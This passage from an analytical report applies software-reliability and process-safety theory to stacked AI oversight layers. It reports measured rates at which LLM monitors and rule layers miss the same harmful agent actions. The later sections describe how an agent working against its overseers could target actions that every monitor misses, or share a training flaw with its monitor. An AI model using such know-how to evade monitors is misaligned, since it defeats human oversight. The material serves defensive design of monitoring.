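Eckhardt and Lee's programs all come from one population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered programs that teams write by deliberately different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. What is difficult for one method may be easy for another, so each has its own difficulty function, θA or θB. The variance then becomes a covariance:

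P(both fail) = (average of θA) × (average of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when one method tends to be strong where the other is weak, and the pair then does better than it would if the two methods failed independently.

Layer A from the previous example misses 91 per cent of a hard tenth of actions and 1 per cent of the rest. If layer B has the same rates but a different hard tenth, each layer still misses 10 per cent of actions overall. On A's hard tenth, both layers miss with probability 0.91 × 0.01, and the same is true on B's. The joint miss rate is about 0.002, compared with 0.01 if the layers failed independently and 0.083 if they shared the same hard tenth.

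The benefit disappears quickly if the hard cases overlap. If half of A's hard actions are also hard for B, the joint miss rate is 0.042. A and B do as well as independent layers only if they share no more than a tenth of their hard actions, the overlap expected by chance.

Real methods probably overlap more than that. Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation between methods from two experiments and found it positive in one and negative in the other, but Littlewood and colleagues describe the negative case as rather contrived. They doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. A safer, more modest result is that, given equally reliable programs, a pair from two different methods should on average do at least as well as a pair from one. Where any one program can save the system, spreading the programs evenly across the methods also helps. With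 five programs and three methods, for example, a split of two, two and one is better than three, one and one.

However, a second method with different weak spots can still be so poor overall that it fails on the first method's hard cases more often than a second copy of the first method would. For an AI developer, a rule layer is a promising addition to a monitor because it works so differently, but only if its rules cover at least some of the actions that are hard for the monitor.

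### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The theory followed a practical proposal from the late 1970s called N-version programming. Several teams write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) explains that the cost of writing several versions mostly limited the idea to safety-critical work, and that cheap AI-written code has led people to experiment with it again.

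The promised reliability depended on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program for a simplified missile-defence system. The program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the task, and each program had to pass a different set of 200 test cases.

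Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a 28th program that had already passed several million tests. Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, the average failure rate was 0.07 per cent, and the worst program failed on just under 1 per cent of inputs.

But at least two of the 27 programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. The excess was far too large to be luck. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99 per cent level.

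In their tables, one program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one program from Irvine failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed on fewer than one input in a thousand, so if the two had failed independently, they would probably never have failed on the same input. The correlation between their failures is 0.59, which looks moderate but is the highest their failure rates allow.

Some programmers had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but sometimes wrong on a computer with limited precision. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot one of the possible arrangements. Knight and Leveson attributed these mistakes to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, not to the specification. About half of the faults they found appeared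 in two or more programs.

Programs with apparently unrelated faults also failed on the same inputs, sometimes because of errors in different parts of the code. Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts this. Two programs can contain different mistakes and still fail together on an input that programmers tend to get wrong.

### The dispute that followed

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the experiment. They argued that it had tested a casual classroom process rather than proper N-version programming. They said the programs were too small, the testing was inadequate, and a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs went into use. They also said their own experiment, with six programs in six languages, had found very few identical faults.

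In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that they had followed the method as Avizienis had published it. Their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment that reported failure rates. They also argued that, to test independence, Avizienis and his colleagues should have counted how often programs in the six-language experiment failed on the same input, rather than counting identical faults. They disputed that the UCLA programs were more diverse, because the 64-page UCLA specification prescribed many of the algorithms, while the Knight and Leveson specification stated only what the program had to do.

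The evidence favors Knight and Leveson on independence. A NASA-led group, which included one of their critics, tested 20 programs from four universities and also found that failures were not independent. The complaint that Knight and Leveson's programs were small is fairer, though it also applies to the UCLA programs. Theirs were at most about a thousand lines long, and they acknowledged that the result might not extend to other applications. They argued only that nobody should calculate the reliability of N-version programming by assuming independence, and never claimed that the technique was useless.

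### What a correlated layer is still worth

Defenders of diversity were right that several programs can still be much more reliable than one, even if they fail together more often than independent programs would. This point tends to get lost in the argument about independence. A table in Knight and Leveson's reply compares the average failure rate of a single program with that of a majority vote among three, for their own experiment and others. These include the NASA experiment and an earlier one by John Kelly, a former student of Avizienis, who tested 18 programs on 100 inputs.

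| Experiment | One program | Vote among three | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 0.0007 | 0.00004 | about 17 times |
| NASA | 0.006 | 0.0002 | 30 times |
| Kelly | 0.27 | 0.20 | 1.35 times |

If Knight and Leveson's programs had failed independently, the vote's failure rate would have been about 0.000001. The actual rate was more than 30 times higher, though still 17 times lower than a single program's. Voting helped Kelly's programs far less, possibly because he deliberately chose difficult inputs. Testing a stack of oversight layers only on hard cases may show a similarly small benefit, while testing mostly on easy cases will overstate the benefit.

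These figures are averages, and Littlewood and colleagues point out that some groups of three in Knight and Leveson's experiment were considerably less reliable than some single programs. In a stack where any layer can block an action, the joint miss rate can't be higher than the best layer's. Adding a layer to such a stack can waste money, but it doesn't let more harmful actions through unless it changes how the other layers work.

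LOPA gives a safeguard either full credit or none. Jin and Summers (2016), in *Dependent, independent, and pseudo-independent protection layers in risk analysis*, argue that treating partly dependent layers as independent may be too optimistic, while ignoring them is too pessimistic. They use a gas pipeline example to distinguish layers that share a component from separate layers that can fail from a common cause, and calculate the combined risk reduction with event trees and fault trees. With a PFD of 0.1 and a beta factor of 0.1, a second layer reduces risk by a further factor of 5.5, whereas LOPA would credit it with either a factor of ten or no reduction.

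The calculation still needs a measured beta factor or correlation. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that if two programs each fail once in a thousand demands, nobody can claim that the pair fails once in a million without measuring the pair. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify the independence assumption for the most demanding uses, such as flight controls, because joint failures would be too rare to observe in any feasible test.

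AI developers have more modest targets, so they can test a whole stack together. Just as 299 cases can support a PFD below 0.01 for one layer, they can support it for a stack if none of them gets past every layer. Supporting a joint miss rate below 0.001 takes about 3,000 cases. A developer who assumed that three layers were independent would expect to support roughly the same 0.001 limit with 29 successful tests of each layer.

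## How often AI layers fail together in tests

To test a stack as a whole, researchers give every layer the same harmful actions and count how many get past all of them. Yang published such a test in October 2026, using 1,119 agent actions, each labelled as one to allow, warn about or block. Only the 560 actions labelled "block" count towards misses.

Five layers judged the proposed actions. One was the rule layer of 174 text patterns, and the other four were monitors running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. The monitors read each action but not its description, because 126 of the 560 descriptions contained a word that revealed the threat. An extra monitor from the Chinese company DeepSeek missed five harmful actions in one collection when it read only the actions, and none when it also read the descriptions.

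Of the 560 harmful actions, 129 come from the benchmark that Yang's project used to tune the rules, 344 from a collection that the team wrote later and used to patch the rules, and 87 from the cloud collection, which the rules did not target.

### What the pairs missed

Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 harmful actions, or 10.5 per cent. Both missed the same 29 actions, or 5.2 per cent of the 560. If their errors were independent, both would have missed about six of the same actions, or 1.1 per cent.

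The rule layer alone missed 75 actions, or 13.4 per cent, more than either monitor. But it and Opus both missed only seven, or 1.3 per cent, and about eight would be expected if their misses were independent. Adding the rule layer to Opus cuts the number of harmful actions that get through by a factor of more than eight, while adding Haiku only halves it, even though Haiku is more accurate than the rule layer.

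In the beta-factor model, the result for Haiku and Opus corresponds to a beta of about 0.46. Ghanem and Al-Bander had assumed 0.70 for checkers that share tools or hosting but run different model versions, which was too pessimistic for this pair. But 0.46 is still very high by engineering standards.

Yang turns each joint miss rate into an effective number of layers:

effective layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

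Here g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. If n independent layers each missed a share g of harmful actions, together they would miss gⁿ. The formula solves for n. For Haiku and Opus it gives

ln(0.0518) / ln(0.1054) = 2.96 / 2.25 ≈ 1.32

so the two monitors are worth about 1.3 independent layers. For the rule layer and Opus the result is 2.06. It is slightly above two because they missed slightly fewer actions together than independence predicts.

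The scale does not always start at one. Two layers that always fail together score exactly one if they have the same miss rate, but more than one if they don't. The lowest possible score is

floor = ln(smallest miss rate) / ln(g)

For the fuel tank, where the alarm has a PFD of 0.1 and the trip 0.01, the floor is 1.33. The pair would score 1.33 even if the alarm failed every time the trip did and so added nothing. Yang also tried a crude blocklist of 50 patterns that missed 85.7 per cent of harmful actions. Its pairs with the monitors had floors of 1.83 to 1.88, so their scores of 1.91 to 1.97 don't show that the layers were nearly independent.

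The table shows results for several stacks. Actions that a layer passes to a person count as missed here, and this stricter count raises the figure for Haiku and Opus from 29 to 35.

| Stack | Harmful actions that all layers missed | Effective layers | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 35 | 1.32 | 1.05 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus | 27 | 1.34 | 1.02 |
| Three Anthropic monitors | 32 | 1.46 | 1.13 |
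| All four monitors | 19 | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Rule layer and GPT-5.5 | 10 | 1.88 | 1.08 |
| Rule layer and Opus | 7 | 2.09 | 1.06 |
| Rule layer and all four monitors | 2 | 2.77 | 1.14 |

Four monitors provide less protection than a rule layer and one monitor. The last row is based on only two actions, so its true value could be from about 2.1 to 3.8.

The monitors in Yang's test also all read the same accurate text of each action. The test therefore doesn't cover the problem He and Yu describe, in which monitors share a faulty source of evidence, as they might in real use.

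### What one more layer catches

On the strict count, the three Anthropic monitors together missed 32 harmful actions. Adding GPT-5.5 reduced that to 19, and adding the rule layer instead reduced it to 4.

Yang repeated this for each of the four ways to choose three monitors and added up the extra catches, so one action can count more than once:

| Layer added to three monitors | Miss rate alone | Extra catches |
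|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rule layer with extra cloud rules | 11.1% | 86 |
| A fourth monitor | 13.3% | 22 |
| Blocklist of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The extra cloud rules made the rule layer a fifth more accurate but added nothing to the stack, because on the cloud collection all four monitors had already caught every harmful action that the new rules caught. A developer who tested only the rule layer would have missed this and reported an improvement. A layer that performs very badly alone can still help, as the blocklist did when it caught a few actions that three monitors had missed.

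This result shows that a layer's own miss rate is a poor guide to what the layer will add. It is too narrow to show that improving a rule layer is usually pointless, because it comes from one set of rules, and all but two of those rules' new catches came from one collection.

### How to count an escalation

GPT-5.5 escalated 47 of the harmful actions to a person, while the Anthropic monitors each escalated between 2 and 17 and the rule layer escalated 3.

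If escalations count as catches, GPT-5.5 missed eight actions, and Opus missed six of those eight. Opus would be expected to miss about one of them if the two models' misses were independent. If escalations count as misses, GPT-5.5 missed 55 actions, and Opus missed 27 of those. This change in scoring alone raises the pair's joint miss rate from 1.1 to 4.8 per cent.

Yang reports that the choice of whether to count escalations as catches reversed five conclusions, and that counting them favoured GPT-5.5 each time. On this lenient count, GPT-5.5 was the most accurate monitor, and its errors were the least correlated with the others'. On the strict count, which excludes escalations, it was ordinary in both respects. The number of actions it added to the three Anthropic monitors' catches fell from 21 to 13, and the apparent benefit of mixing vendors halved. The fifth conclusion concerned joint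 miss rates in one collection. Pairs containing the rule layer had significantly lower rates than pairs of monitors in six of 12 comparisons on the lenient count and in all 12 on the strict one. Some of these are changes of degree rather than reversals, but any of them could affect which layer a developer buys.

A real reviewer will stop some escalated actions and approve others, so neither count fits. If the reviewer approved one in ten of the harmful actions escalated to them, GPT-5.5 and the reviewer would together miss about 2.3 per cent of harmful actions. If the reviewer approved 86 per cent, as the testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts did, they would together miss about 8.6 per cent. A developer needs to know the reviewer's miss rate before choosing how to count escalations.

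The main result does not depend on this choice. Opus and the rule layer missed seven actions together on either count.

### How far to trust the result for the rule layer

The estimated joint miss rate of the rule layer and Opus is based on only seven joint misses, so its 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 0.5 to 2.6 per cent. At the upper end, the rule layer would cut Opus's misses by a factor of four instead of eight.

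Yang also tested whether the layers were independent, which requires stronger evidence than failing to find dependence. The test used the odds ratio, which is the odds that a monitor misses an action the rule layer missed, divided by the odds that it misses an action the rule layer caught. Independent layers have an odds ratio of one. Yang decided in advance to accept a pair as independent only if the data placed the ratio between a half and two, and none of the four pairs passed. For the rule layer and GPT-5.5, the data were consistent with a ratio anywhere from 0.3 to 10.

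All four pairs passed a looser test, which required only a correlation below 0.30. But GPT-5.5 and Sonnet also passed as a pair, even though their errors were clearly related, so Yang rejected the test. The results show only that the rule layer's errors had no detectable link with the monitors' errors, which is not enough for LOPA.

Pooling the three collections may also make the rule layer look more independent than it is. When Yang combined two of the collections, the DeepSeek monitor's errors had a correlation of 0.06 with the rule layer's, compared with 0.13 and 0.11 in each collection separately. The rule layer did badly on the cloud actions, missing 52.9 per cent, while DeepSeek did better there than elsewhere. This difference partly hid their tendency to miss the same actions within each collection. The odds ratios for the four main monitors shift in the same direction when Yang separates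 the collections.

None of these within-collection links is statistically significant, but they are large enough to matter. In the collection the team wrote later, the rule layer missed 6.1 per cent and DeepSeek missed 10.5 per cent. With a correlation of 0.11, their joint miss rate would be more than twice what it would be if they failed independently. A company whose agents do one kind of work should therefore test the pair on that kind of work.

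On the cloud actions, the rule layer's high miss rate matters more than its independence. A layer that misses 52.9 per cent of harmful actions can't do much better than halve the number that get through, unless it happens to catch the ones the other layer misses.

Yang's own project built the rule layer and all three collections, so Yang also ran the rule layer and three Anthropic monitors on 558 risky code snippets from another team. Every layer missed most of them, with the rule layer letting through 431 and the monitors between 336 and 407. Pairs that included the rule layer were no longer nearly independent, but fell about halfway between complete dependence and independence. They were still more independent than pairs of monitors, which were much closer to complete dependence.

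Yang requested Opus 5 for all the monitors, but the provider used Opus 4.8 for 50 of the 112 batches, and 36 of those substitutions were visible only in a field in the call record. Opus 4.8 judged 79 per cent of the harmful cloud actions but only 32 per cent of those in the tuning benchmark, so differences between the collections could partly be due to differences between the models. Yang had planned to keep only the more common version, but the main analysis keeps both because dropping one would have left only 279 of the 560 harmful actions.

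This probably didn't create the main result. In a repeat run with fixed versions of all three Anthropic monitors, pairs of monitors scored 1.20 to 1.37 effective layers and pairs with the rule layer scored 1.88 to 2.18. But nobody in any of these tests was trying to defeat the layers, so the scores apply only to harm that doesn't adapt to them.

### Nine judges, about two votes

Several larger studies have measured how often language models make the same mistakes, mostly on tasks other than guarding an agent. Ghanem and Al-Bander took their figure from one of these, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Kohli showed pairs of sentences to nine models from seven families and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct.

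On 1,000 such pairs, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The formula for the effective size of a panel then gives

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

independent votes. Two other sets of 1,000 items gave 2.35 and 2.48. Rewording the question hardly changed the result, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

The majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model. Kohli calculated that a majority vote of independent models with the same error rates would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time.

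How often every model is wrong on the same item matters most for a stack in which any layer can block. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. By Yang's formula, that equals about 2.6 effective layers, so the nine judges look only slightly better as a stack than as a voting panel.

Adding more judges does not help much. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used 32 models on items from the same source and still found only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. The paper also shows that the effective number depends on what the panel is for. The same 32 models reproduced the spread of human opinion as well as 2.3 to 3.8 people drawn at random would, and a measure of how varied the models' errors were gave 4.2 to 6.5. The effective-vote figure is the closest to what a developer of oversight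 layers needs, because it depends only on whether each model was right or wrong.

Kohli's models, which include GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now old. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer ones in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* by asking them which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. But their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as would be expected if their errors were independent. As a voting panel, the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

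Matching sentences and ranking answers differ from spotting a destructive command, and reasonable people disagree about some of the answers counted as errors. Still, the correlations resemble those for agent actions. The median correlation between two of Yang's monitors was 0.43 on the strict count.

### Changing vendors

A developer might expect monitors from different companies to fail more independently. The measured benefit is small:

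| Study | Measure | Same company or family | Different companies or families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Correlation of errors | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Correlation of errors | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Yang | Effective layers in a pair | 1.22–1.32 | 1.26–1.44 |

In Kohli's study, the three most closely correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, 0.60. Yang's highest scores involve GPT-5.5, whose verdicts came from an older, poorly documented collection. Without GPT-5.5, the best pair from different companies scored 1.34, barely above the best Anthropic pair.

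*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison. It uses multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and the other with 71. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on the larger leaderboard and 60 per cent on the smaller. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have matched 13 and 33 per cent of the time, respectively.

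Models from the same company agreed on their errors more often, by about seven percentage points on the larger leaderboard and two on the smaller. Sharing a base architecture added about eight points on the larger one. Most of the excess agreement therefore remained between models that shared neither company nor architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company, architecture and size.

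This figure measures how often two models agree when both are wrong. It leaves out how often both are wrong, so it is not a joint miss rate. A monitor that can only allow or block misses a harmful action by allowing it, so two monitors that miss the same action always agree. The study does suggest that the models share particular mistakes, because models that were only guessing would spread their answers more widely.

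Using the same model twice is clearly worse than using different models, at least for writing code. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) adapted the Knight and Leveson experiment to 12 models and 224 programming problems. Majority voting among three or five programs achieved 43 or 44 per cent of the gain that independent failures would have produced overall, but less than 30 per cent when one model had written all the programs. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt.

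### Hard cases or similar models?

Some of this overlap would occur even between models with nothing in common, because some cases are harder than others, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts. The rest may come from what the models share, such as training data. If a developer chooses a second monitor with a different training history, it could avoid mistakes that come from shared training, but it might do no better on cases that are hard for all models.

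Yang tried to separate the two for each pair of monitors by scoring each action's difficulty according to how many of the other layers missed it, then comparing actions of similar difficulty. Any excess of joint misses that disappears in this comparison can be attributed to difficulty. When the score was based on the other two monitors alone, difficulty explained 54 per cent of the excess, or 62 per cent on the strict count. When the score also included the rule layer, those figures fell to 32 and 48 per cent. Yang concludes that the data cannot establish how much of the excess is due to difficulty.

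Yang also checked whether disguised commands, such as encoded ones, were fooling pairs of monitors. Two monitors missed a disguised command together less often than a plain command of similar difficulty, although very few joint misses involved a disguise.

Kohli measured an item's difficulty by how much people disagreed about it. Even when split into ten levels, difficulty explained only 13 to 34 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

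Kohli also simulated human panels by drawing ten labels at random from each item's hundred. The draws were separate, so any correlation between the simulated people can come only from some items being harder than others. Each panel of ten was worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, which implies a correlation of 0.08 to 0.16, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the models on the same items. As a rough estimate, the items' difficulty for people accounts for between a fifth and a half of the models' correlation.

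*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that training accounts for part of the rest. The researchers compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, using a score that is zero when two models agree as often as their accuracy predicts. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions raised the score only slightly, so difficulty did not explain the trend.

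The trend was steeper among models trained further to follow instructions. Falcon 3 and Llama 3.1 scored 0.04 as a pair in their basic versions and 0.17 in their instruction-trained versions. The score for Falcon and Mistral rose from 0.02 to 0.16. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may use similar data for this stage. Mamba, which has an unusual architecture, also became more like the others after instruction training, but it remained less similar to Llama and Mistral than a Falcon model with an ordinary architecture did. The comparison covers only a few small models and doesn't prove what caused the increase.

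Hossain and colleagues also adjusted for difficulty, measured by the errors of five weaker models. The correlation between leading models' errors stayed at 0.47 on one dataset and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. This is weaker evidence against difficulty as the explanation than it seems. On the first dataset, the weaker models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with the leading models' errors, so they were a poor guide to what the leading models find hard, and adjusting for them could hardly have changed the result.

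These studies disagree partly because they define "difficult" differently. A command might fool every current model because they all learned from similar text, while an experienced database administrator would spot the danger at once. This counts as a hard case if other models set the difficulty score, but as a mistake the models share if people set it. Adding another model of the same general kind is unlikely to help either way.

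### Looking for layers that miss different cases

Yang's rule layer is the best example so far of a layer that misses different cases than a monitor does. Yang did not test a filter, which is a trained classifier and might seem different enough from a chat model to fail separately.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports a related test, in which two classifier-like models and three ordinary language models graded 5,003 items, such as whether an essay met a given criterion. The classifier-like models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong grade 96.0 per cent of the time, against the 50.3 per cent expected if their errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5 and 47.9 per cent.

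The Decider is a retrained version of the language model Qwen, so its similarity to other language models is not very surprising. Some of the shared errors may also reflect grading conventions that nobody told the models about. A filter trained on examples of real attacks could behave differently, but the fact that it produces no written output doesn't justify counting it as independent of a monitor.

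False alarms may overlap less than misses do. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) compares five models that searched computer records for signs of an intrusion. In one comparison, they raised 37 distinct false alarms. Two models shared one of these, and the other 36 each came from a single model. But Yang's rule layer and the DeepSeek monitor overlapped more. Each raised 17 false alarms on 246 harmless actions, and they had six in common.

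False alarms that don't overlap are useful if several models must agree before the system responds, because a false alarm from one model then has no effect. But in a stack where any layer can block an action, these false alarms add up, and each new layer brings more of them even if it catches few new harmful actions.

Pairing a strong monitor with a weak one is one of the more promising ideas. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.07 between leading and weaker models, far below the 0.56 among GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. If the same correlations held for missed harmful actions, two leading monitors that each miss 8 per cent of those actions would both miss 4.8 per cent. A leading monitor and a weaker one that misses 34 per cent would both miss only 3.6 per cent, so the weaker monitor would be the better second layer even though it misses about four times as many. But if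 it also flagged a third of harmless actions, few developers could let it block everything it flagged.

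## Whether the rules fit a system that may work against its overseers

Yang warns that a score near two effective layers does not guarantee protection against an attack aimed at the actions both layers miss. Such an attack might come from an outsider, or from the agent itself if it had aims its overseers would reject and was capable enough to pursue them. Some critics think this possibility makes the comparison with valves and level switches useless.

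### The objection, step by step

1. Plant safeguards fail without intent. The gauge at Buncefield stuck, but it did not wait for a night when the switch was out of action.
2. A capable AI system working against its overseers might look for the actions that every layer misses, and choose one of those.
3. A miss rate measured on ordinary harmful actions then says little about the miss rate on the actions this system would choose.
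4. If developers trained the agent and its monitor in similar ways, whatever turned the agent against its overseers may also have weakened the monitor.
5. Multiplying the layers' miss rates could therefore give a badly wrong answer, even if tests had found the layers independent.

The third step is stronger than it may look. In the earlier example, two layers each miss 91 per cent of a hard tenth of harmful actions and 1 per cent of the rest. If their hard tenths overlap only by chance, 1 per cent of all harmful actions are hard for both. On ordinary cases, the joint miss rate is exactly 1 per cent and the layers' misses are uncorrelated, so the pair passes any test of independence. But an opponent who picks only actions that are hard for both gets past the pair 0.91 × 0.91, or 83 per cent, of the time.

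If the two layers' hard tenths did not overlap, the opponent's best choice would be an action that is hard for one layer, and it would get past both only 0.9 per cent of the time. The size of the overlap affects how often ordinary errors get past both layers, but an opponent who can find the overlap can exploit a small one just as effectively as a large one.

The fourth step concerns the first half of AIChE's definition, which requires a protection layer to be independent of the initiating event. Dung and Mai attribute the overlap among cheap alignment methods to their common training pipeline, and cite an experiment in which several standard methods together failed to remove a hidden bad behaviour from a model. A monitor trained in the same pipeline as the agent might have the same flaw.

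Suppose one training run in twenty leaves a flaw that both turns the agent against its overseers and makes the monitor miss 90 per cent of the agent's harmful actions. For agents from the other nineteen runs, the monitor misses 10 per cent. Its average miss rate over all twenty runs is 14 per cent, but its miss rate for deliberate harm is 90 per cent, because only the agent from the flawed run causes harm deliberately.

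### Two arguments from the forums

The magazine Foom posted an article to LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, about Dung and Mai's study. One reader replied that studying whether failures are correlated "doesn't matter when you have an intelligent adversary", because the adversary can cause normally separate failures to happen together. The reader wanted AI safety to borrow only from fields that face intelligent opponents, but acknowledged that the analysis might help with current systems. The article's author accepted the criticism.

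The reader is right about correlations measured on ordinary cases, as the pair with zero correlation shows. But an opponent can make two layers fail together only if some action gets past both, and whether such an action exists depends on what the layers have in common. In the example, this overlap accounts for the entire difference between 83 per cent and 0.9 per cent. Dung and Mai's list of conditions also covers more than accidents, since it includes models that feign good behaviour and models that collude.

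In *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, OscarD (2025) argues for spending a limited budget on one highly secure layer rather than several weak ones, because an intelligent opponent can probe every layer and aim at its weakest point. Above some level of skill, the opponent can get through any number of weak layers with little extra effort, much as a state's hackers could get through any number of consumer-grade firewalls. A commenter, Chris Leong, compared a stack of weak layers to six children standing in front of a tank.

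Another commenter, zeshen, replied that safety engineers add a second barrier because even a good one sometimes fails, and that they don't see defence in depth as a choice between many weak barriers and one strong one. OscarD answered that limited resources force that choice anyway.

Suppose three independent layers each miss 10 per cent of ordinary errors, while a single stronger layer misses 1 per cent. Together, the three let through 0.1 per cent of errors, a tenth as many as the single layer. But an opponent who can defeat any layer weaker than the single one would get past all three. A developer should therefore choose the three layers if it expects mostly mistakes and the single layer if it expects a capable opponent.

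OscarD also acknowledges that a weak layer can delay an attacker or reveal that an attack is under way. Detection may matter more for AI agents than for armies, because a developer who catches an agent once can withdraw it. If an agent must take ten separate harmful actions to reach its goal, and a layer misses each with probability 0.5, the chance that it misses all ten is about 0.1 per cent. The layer helps much less if the agent can repeat an action that has already worked, and it only halves the risk if one action is enough.

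### What terrorism analysts found

Bridges and colleagues advise engineers to use event trees or fault trees instead of LOPA when safeguards are not independent. That may not be enough for a system that may work against its overseers. According to the National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, event trees alone are insufficient for modelling terrorism, because terrorists are intelligent adversaries who make decisions to pursue their own aims.

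Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, show how risk estimates go wrong. They were responding to analysts who saw no fundamental difference between estimating the probability of an attack and that of a natural disaster or an engineering failure. In one of their examples, an attacker can choose plan A, which has a 30 per cent chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60 per cent chance. Without a defence, a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can reduce the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from each plan to 200,000.

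A conventional analysis predicts that the attacker will choose B, so the defender should concentrate on B. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. There is a 40 per cent chance that it would not, and the attacker would then switch to A. Defending only against B saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the defence saves 576,000:

0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

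The defender's estimates of 30 and 60 per cent were correct, but the defender mistakenly ignored what the attacker could learn before acting. The conventional advice would be right if the attacker's research could not change those estimates much. A developer who knows a monitor's miss rate is in a similar position, because the rate doesn't account for what the agent might learn about the monitor.

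Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence whose worst case is least bad across all the probabilities the attacker might act on. *Nature plays with dice* makes a related recommendation for a defender with several sites to protect. The defender should spend on priority sites, where money has the most effect, if the threat is chance, but should spread the money to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable sites if the threat is a strategic opponent. By the same reasoning, a developer worried about mistakes should improve the stack on the most common kinds of harmful action, while one worried about an opponent should start with the kind the stack handles worst.

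### How process engineers deal with intruders

The definition of an independent protection layer already excludes some of the layers the critics worry about. If the initiating event is an agent trying to evade oversight, any layer the agent can defeat fails the independence test and gets no credit, however well it catches mistakes. This reply preserves the rule, but it may leave very few layers to count, and someone still has to work out which layers the agent can defeat.

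Process engineers face the same problem from intruders. The 2016 edition of the standard for automatic shutdown systems requires plants to assess the security of those systems and design them to withstand the risks they find (Cusimano and Gale, 2018, *Addressing the Security Requirements in Functional Safety Standard IEC 61511-1:2016*). In 2017 the Triton malware targeted one of these protection layers, the safety system of a plant in the Middle East.

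Marszal's *Managing the Cybersecurity Threat to Hazardous Process Plants* describes a way to carry out the assessment without failure probabilities. For each accident scenario in the plant's existing hazard study, the reviewer asks whether an intruder who had taken over the control system could cause the initiating event and, if so, whether the intruder could also disable every safeguard. The scenario needs no further review if there is at least one safeguard the intruder could not disable. If the intruder could disable them all, the severity of the accident determines how strict the plant's computer security must be, on a scale from one to four.

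Marszal counts control loops, automatic shutdown systems and operators' responses to alarms as hackable, but not relief valves. In his example, a reactor can overheat and melt if its supply of cooling hydrogen fails. Its three safeguards are two operator responses to alarms and one automatic shutdown. Ordinary LOPA might give these a good deal of credit, but Marszal gives them none in his review, because an intruder could hide the problem from the operators and freeze the shutdown system. The plant needs security level two if the accident would kill one person, and level four if it would release a toxic cloud and kill several people off the site. Few plants could reach level four without expensive changes. Marszal suggests adding a simple analogue circuit that does the same job as the digital shutdown and that no intruder can reach through the network.

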